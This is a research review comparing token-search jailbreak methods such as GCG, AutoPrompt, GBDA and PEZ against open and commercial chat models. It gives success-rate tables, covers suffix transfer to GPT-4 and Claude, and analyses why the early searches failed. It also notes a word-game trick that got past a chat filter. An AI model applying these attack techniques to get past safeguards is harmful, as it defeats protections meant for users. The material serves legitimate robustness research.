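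Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *HarmBench*. They ran all four searches on 200 new harmful requests, adapting the older methods with ideas from GCG, much as the July study had done. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded when each had its own search, and the share that succeeded when sent without an attack.

| Model | Plain request | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
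|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 16.3% | 18.2% | 75.5% | 90.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 14.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 36.0% |

GCG led AutoPrompt on all five models, and by 40 percentage points on the larger Vicuna. AutoPrompt's near-tie with GCG in the July study therefore does not hold for Vicuna in general. On Vicuna, requests with GBDA or PEZ suffixes did slightly worse than requests with no suffix.

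In this retest, optimising one suffix for several requests did not improve GCG's success rate. On the smallest Llama 2 Chat model, shared suffixes succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 34.5% for separate suffixes. This reverses the July result and makes it seem more likely that the 84% came from a lucky run.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested a fixed collection of jailbreaks written by people. Their average success rate was 47.5% on the smaller Vicuna but only 0.1% on the smallest Llama 2 Chat, well below GCG on both. But nobody adapted these prompts to the model or the request, whereas GCG ran a new search each time. Even for a 7-billion-parameter model, that search took about 20 minutes per request on an AI graphics processor, the A100.

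The success rates in this retest may be lower partly because it used a different judge. The July study's automatic check only looked for stock refusal phrases. On standard requests, Mazeika and colleagues found that this check agreed with human judgements 71% of the time, compared with 95% for their own trained classifier. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports much higher success rates with a stock-phrase check than with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

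The two retests differ on whether larger models are harder to attack. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found smaller models easier to attack with GCG and suggests that the optimisation is harder on larger ones. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within model families. In their Llama 2 Chat results, GCG did best on the largest version, but there was no steady trend with size.

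AdvBench is also repetitive. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct harmful behaviours in it, and Meade and colleagues note that 25 of its requests include the word "bomb". An "unseen" request may therefore be a rewording of one the search had already used. This makes high rates on unseen requests less impressive, though it affects all four search methods alike.

### Transfer to commercial models

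Zou and colleagues tested transfer to commercial models with four suffixes. They optimised two on Vicuna alone and a third on two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, then joined these three to make the fourth. The table gives success rates on 388 new requests. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked.

| Model | Plain request | Instruction to begin agreeably | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any suffix |
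|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM 2's figures are not directly comparable with the others, because the researchers sampled eight responses from it for each prompt and counted a success if any complied. The 2.1% for Claude 2 corresponds to about eight requests. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification.

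The paper's figures are inconsistent here too. Elsewhere in the text, the rates are 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models. The introduction also mentions three source models, but the description of the experiment lists four. The largest discrepancy, for GPT-4, is 26 of the 388 requests, which is enough to change whether the attack worked more than half the time.

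Zou and colleagues caution against reading the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as proof that newer models are more robust. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, and research on image classifiers has found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and another trained to imitate it. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been an unusually easy target for suffixes optimised on Vicuna. The researchers propose testing this with open models that imitate Claude or GPT-4. Suffixes they optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better on average across several commercial models, but the average does not show whether attacks on Claude itself improved.

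The chat website for Claude also appeared to filter out some prompts before they reached the model, so a low success rate there would not measure the model's own resistance. A person could sometimes get around the filter by first playing a word game with Claude 2 that replaced key terms in the request. Manual changes also helped on GPT-3.5, where one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and nearly all then worked.

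Mazeika and colleagues later optimised new suffixes on Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat and tried them on commercial models. The suffixes raised the success rate from 16.5% to 45.6% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but only from 10.0% to 14.0% on the June version of GPT-4 and from zero to 1.2% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues had told the companies about their attack before publishing it, so the developers may have strengthened these versions against it.

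## Which explanations of the limited success hold up

Seven explanations could account for the poor results of early prompt search. Gradients may have been a poor guide to the effect of swapping whole tokens, the searches may have got stuck, or their budgets may have been too small. Researchers may have chosen targets that were hard to reach, and fixed text after the attacker's tokens may have weakened those tokens' influence on the output. Safety training may have made chat models harder to attack, or researchers may have been working on a different problem. Each explanation fits only some of the cases. The evidence is strongest for the choice of target and the way a method picks its swaps, and weaker for bad gradients and small budgets.

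Because the methods had very different original goals, their first results are a poor guide to how well they would work on chat models. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate that either 2023 study measured on Vicuna.

| Method | Original goal | Original model | Attacker's control | Original criterion | Best rate on Vicuna, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (2017) | Wrong label | News classifier | Up to 10% of characters | Changed label | Not tested |
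| Trigger search (2019) | One attack for many inputs | Classifiers, GPT-2 | A few added tokens | Changed label, chosen answer or racist text | Not tested |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | Measuring knowledge | BERT, RoBERTa | A few added tokens | Correct answer | 98%, compliance |
| GBDA (2021) | Wrong label, same meaning | Text classifiers | Any token in the text | Changed label | 6%, compliance |
| Red model (2022) | Offensive replies | Gopher | The whole question | Classifier's verdict | Not tested |
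| PEZ (2023) | Reusable prompts | CLIP, GPT-2 | The prompt | Image similarity, accuracy | 11%, compliance |
| ARCA (2023) | Finding failures before release | GPT-2, GPT-J | All text before the output | Exact output | 8%, toxic word |
| GCG (2023) | Jailbreaking | Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat | 20 tokens | Exact string or compliance | 100%, compliance |

### Why 8% and 95% are not comparable

On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time in June 2023, and AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of single requests in July. Yet ARCA had beaten AutoPrompt on GPT-2 when Jones and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates.

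The two percentages come from different tasks. In the June study by Carlini and colleagues, the attack started from a harmless conversation and had to make the model include an unrelated insult in its reply. In the July study, the user's message already asked for something harmful, the search tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. Even without an attack, Vicuna complied with some harmful requests, but it would very rarely insult someone who had asked an ordinary question. ARCA could use up to 30 tokens and AutoPrompt only 20, and the two studies may have used different versions of Vicuna.

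AutoPrompt's 25% success rate on exact strings is a slightly closer match for the June task. But those strings averaged 16 tokens, compared with one to three in June, and no conversation came before them.

Later critics have found similar problems across the field. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that a useful check on attacks against image classifiers does not work for chat models. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, so if the attack fails, the test is faulty. Even unlimited text attacks on chat models often fail unless a person puts in considerable work, so a failure could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

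Schwinn and colleagues also object that language models used as judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing, and that companies can change a proprietary judge between studies. The first objection is too harsh on the best judges, since Mazeika and colleagues' classifier agreed with people 95% of the time on standard requests. Their objection to overall scores is stronger, because some benchmarks count copyright infringement as a security failure, so a model can get a worse score for reproducing text that its developers never trained it to withhold.

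One proposed remedy is to study simpler goals that researchers can measure reliably. One such goal, used in *Claudini*, is to force a model to output random tokens, because a program can compute the loss without judging whether an answer is harmful.

### Misleading gradients

The best evidence on gradients comes from *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which tested 14 search methods on four open chat models: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Each method attacked 15 harmful requests three times, searching for a 20-token suffix that would make the model begin its reply agreeably. Computation was limited to roughly that of one original GCG run. *TROPT* ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached, and a gap of more than 1.48 places in average rank was statistically significant.

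HotFlip performed significantly worse than every other method. This version always made the swap that the gradient ranked first, without computing the true loss beforehand. Its result fits the linear-estimate example, in which the gradient ranked the worst token first.

But a search can do well without a gradient. One of the 14 methods, RAL, replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it shortlists tokens at random, and then computes the exact loss of 32 candidates per step. Its average rank was about 5, which was not statistically different from GCG's 4.5. PAL, which is the same method with real gradients, ranked about 3. This suggests that the gradient helps, although PAL also tested 128 candidates per step instead of 32, which may explain part of the difference.

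*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on the same tolerance for error. It uses a predicted gradient to make GCG's shortlist and the true loss to make the final choice, so the prediction does not have to be exact.

Misleading gradients explain HotFlip's failure well and may partly explain PEZ's, since neither method tests a replacement before moving on. They are a poor explanation for the failures of AutoPrompt and ARCA, which compute the exact loss of every token on their shortlists.

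### Searches that get stuck

Updating one position at a time probably limited AutoPrompt's success. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the old methods on 18 open models, following the HarmBench protocol. The table gives success rates on six of the models and the average for all 18. Zephyr had no safety training, and R2D2's developers trained it specifically to resist GCG.

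| Model | Plain request | PEZ | GBDA | Trigger search | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 84.5% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 79.8% | 77.3% | 90.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.8% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 28.8% | 74.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 28.3% | 26.0% | 28.7% | 25.3% | 29.0% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 15.7% |
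| R2D2 7B | 24.5% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Average of 18 | 43.4% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 56.4% | 69.8% |

On average, AutoPrompt raised the success rate by 13 percentage points over a plain request, and GCG raised it by 26. The main difference between the two algorithms is that GCG draws its swaps from all positions, although repeated candidates may also have lowered AutoPrompt's success rate, as in the July 2023 comparison.

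Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar advantage on a task that involves no refusals. They attacked text-retrieval models by adding 30 tokens to a passage so that it would rank highly in searches. PAL, MAC (another GCG variant) and GCG itself took the top three places, ahead of other methods including AutoPrompt and ARCA.

This advantage may arise partly because some tokens in an optimised prompt matter much more than others. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find prompts with the same effect as ordinary sentences. They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. One token, often a punctuation mark, usually mattered far more than the rest. If jailbreak suffixes are similar, a search that divides its steps evenly among the positions will use most of them on tokens that hardly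 matter. The study only tested prompts that reproduce the effect of harmless text, so the link to jailbreaks is a guess.

GBDA and PEZ failed more completely. Averaged over the 18 models, requests with their suffixes succeeded no more often than plain requests. Both methods also did worse than most others in Ben-Tov and Sharif's main test, which gave every method the same compute limit. In that test, GBDA drew 100 samples from its final probabilities and kept the one with the lowest loss, which should have reduced the damage shown in the rounding example.

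But continuous search can work, as the later relaxations in *Claudini* showed. The weakness of GBDA and PEZ lies in how they convert between continuous values and discrete tokens, or perhaps in their settings.

If searches get stuck, disturbing them occasionally should help, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Claudini*, an AI agent wrote an algorithm that searches until it stops improving, changes a few tokens, searches again and keeps the new result only if it is better. This algorithm succeeded on 80% of requests against OpenAI's open safety classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing method, though the two also differed in other ways. On random targets, an algorithm that replaced tokens at random whenever it stalled reached a loss of 0.37, worse than the 0.12 reached by the best algorithm without this feature.

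### Budgets, settings and starting points

Small search budgets lowered some methods' success rates. Jones and colleagues' searches were far shorter than those of July 2023. When Lian and colleagues gave GCG 60 seconds per request instead of 15, its success rate rose from 44% to 74% on Vicuna but only from 19% to 26% on Mistral 7B, so the benefit of extra time depends heavily on the model.

Unequal computing budgets are a weaker explanation for the differences between methods. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated their ranking with a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of the computation, and HotFlip came last every time. The order barely changed at a third (rank correlation 0.98) and changed a lot only at a thirtieth (0.58).

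A method's settings can matter as much as its budget. *Claudini* used an automatic tuner to try 100 settings for each of 25 existing attacks. For the strongest of them, tuning lowered the average loss on new random targets from 4.02 to 2.45. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of a target token rose from about 2% to 9%. Most tests of the old methods on chat models used either their inventors' settings for another task or settings copied from GCG. Tuning might therefore narrow some of the gaps, including those for GBDA and PEZ.

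The starting point may matter even more. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, placed each request in a long hand-written template and added a 25-token suffix. Their search used no gradients. At each step it replaced a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at random and kept the change if it made an agreeable first word more likely. They tested the attack on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

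| Attack on Llama 2 Chat 7B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Template alone | 0% |
| Template and random search | 50% |
| The same, starting from a suffix that worked on an easier request | 100% |

One run of this random search tried at most 10,000 altered suffixes, compared with 256,000 for GCG in July 2023. With a good starting point, this simple search broke a model that much longer gradient searches had failed to break. The researchers never ran the random search without the template, so the success can't be credited to the search alone, even though the template achieved nothing by itself.

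Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the effect of the starting point separately on Gemma 3. They attached each suffix to 100 new requests and scored it by the average harmfulness of the model's answers. Suffixes that started from a hand-written instruction to answer agreeably had more than twice the median score of those that started from random tokens, though results varied more between runs. GCG can also drift towards such instructions by itself. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their suffixes, which had started as arbitrary text, contained readable words that roughly asked for an agreeable restatement of the request.

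*Claudini* shows how much a search from an ordinary starting point can miss. In its random-token test, the prompt was longer than the target, so a short instruction to repeat the target could in principle have solved the task, but none of the existing methods found one. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put the target itself into the starting text, which reduced its average loss on new targets to 0.04. But this version did worse than the best tuned existing method in a later test on prompt injection, so the trick had improved the random-token score without producing a better attack.

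### Rare strings and agreeable openings

The choice of target is one of the most clearly supported explanations, because AutoPrompt did far better on Vicuna when the goal changed from making the model output an exact string to making it comply. The success criterion changed along with the target, but an attacker who wants a harmful answer cares about compliance anyway.

Short, ordinary targets are also easier to reach. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which searches succeeded more easily when the target was short and came from a familiar source such as Wikipedia. The insults in the June test were short but very unusual as replies to polite questions. Consistent with this pattern, ARCA got GPT-2 to produce most senators' names but failed on most three-token insults.

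A better target did little for GBDA, whose search could not lower the loss enough. Later work suggests that agreeable openings are far from ideal targets. Ben-Tov and Sharif disabled refusals in a version of Gemma 3 and used the openings of its answers as the target for the normal model. This raised their median score across new requests by a factor of more than 1.5. Changing the loss formula while keeping the standard target brought no consistent gain. Because the search method and everything else stayed the same, the result is good evidence about the target, although it comes from a single model.

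Lian and colleagues go further and reject any single target. Their attack builds a readable prompt token by token and accepts any response with the intended meaning, and it succeeded on 89.4% of requests on average. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of changing the target, because the search method also changed. The search also used the HarmBench classifier to detect success, so it could continue for up to 25,000 nodes until a response passed the kind of classifier that the HarmBench protocol uses for scoring.

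By contrast, Andriushchenko and colleagues targeted only the first word of the reply. Zou and colleagues had warned that such a short target might produce a suffix that changes the subject. The hand-written template probably prevented this, because it specified the format of the rest of the answer. How much the target has to specify therefore depends on what the rest of the prompt already specifies.

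### Text between the attacker and the reply

In the June study, attacks on LLaMA were much less successful when fixed text followed the attacker's tokens. When Carlini and colleagues moved the tokens from before the question to after it, ARCA improved greatly and GBDA's success rate rose from 1% to 10%, so the effect was not limited to one algorithm.

The same change made no clear difference to either attack on Vicuna, so something else must have been the main obstacle once the model had been trained as an assistant.

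The marker that opens the model's turn cannot have been decisive either, because it also came after the attacker's tokens in July 2023, when AutoPrompt and GCG succeeded on nearly every request to Vicuna. However, those searches had an easier target.

The last position may still be valuable. Melamed and colleagues found that the most influential token was typically a punctuation mark at the end of the prompt, which they attribute to language models predicting each token from the ones before it. In a chat, the template fills that position. Most work on GCG has put the attacker's tokens at the end of the user's message, as close to the reply as possible. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) instead varies whether they go before or after the request.

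### Safety training

Chat models differ greatly in how well they resist the same attack. In the July 2023 study, every method ended with a higher average loss on exact strings for Llama 2 Chat than for Vicuna:

| Method | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The strings, search lengths and numbers of tokens were the same, so the difference comes from the models. Safety training is the most likely cause, since Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences and Vicuna from imitation, but the two also had different base models. Llama 3.1 was harder still in Lian and colleagues' results, with GCG succeeding 15.7% of the time and AutoPrompt 6.3%.

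But safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because the same methods also failed on tasks that gave the model nothing to refuse. ARCA and GBDA missed most of the harmless solutions in the brute-force control on GPT-2, and nearly all the early methods did badly on the hidden phrases of the Trojan Detection Challenge. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared how the methods ranked on chat models and on text-retrieval models, which never refuse, and found a correlation of 0.94. When a method does worse than others, the main reason therefore seems to be its search.

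A model can also resist a particular search even though some other prompt would work. Andriushchenko and colleagues eventually got all 50 of their requests past the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, and past Llama 3. Lian and colleagues reached a 45% success rate on Llama 3.1 with their normal budget and more than 80% with more attempts.

R2D2's training against GCG worked so well that adding a GCG suffix lowered the success rate from 24.5% to 10.5%. But TAP, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, succeeded 77.3% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on their own set of requests with a prompt that included an example of the unwanted behaviour. A developer who had tested R2D2 only with gradient-guided suffixes would have badly overestimated its safety.

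### A problem that nobody had tried to solve

Zou and colleagues suggest that token-search jailbreaks came late partly because earlier researchers attacked classifiers and focused on preserving the text's meaning. They add that extracting harmful answers became a reasonable goal only once language models were capable enough to give them.

The dates fit this account. AutoPrompt appeared in 2020, and in July 2023 it broke Vicuna with little more than a new target and a larger budget. Vicuna had been available only since March 2023. Before open chat models existed, an attacker could run a search on GPT-2, which had not learned to refuse, or try to attack ChatGPT without access to its weights. The exceptions, ARCA and the 2019 trigger for GPT-2, aimed at harmful text without trying to preserve meaning, but both targeted models that had not been trained to refuse.

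This explains why few people tried, but it accounts less well for the failed attempts. In June 2023, ARCA and GBDA still did badly against an aligned model, even though they were free to produce gibberish. GBDA was also among the weaker methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, which ran it without the penalties that had kept its texts fluent and close to the original. AutoPrompt's search already worked reasonably well, so dropping the habits of classifier research was enough, but GBDA also needed a better search.
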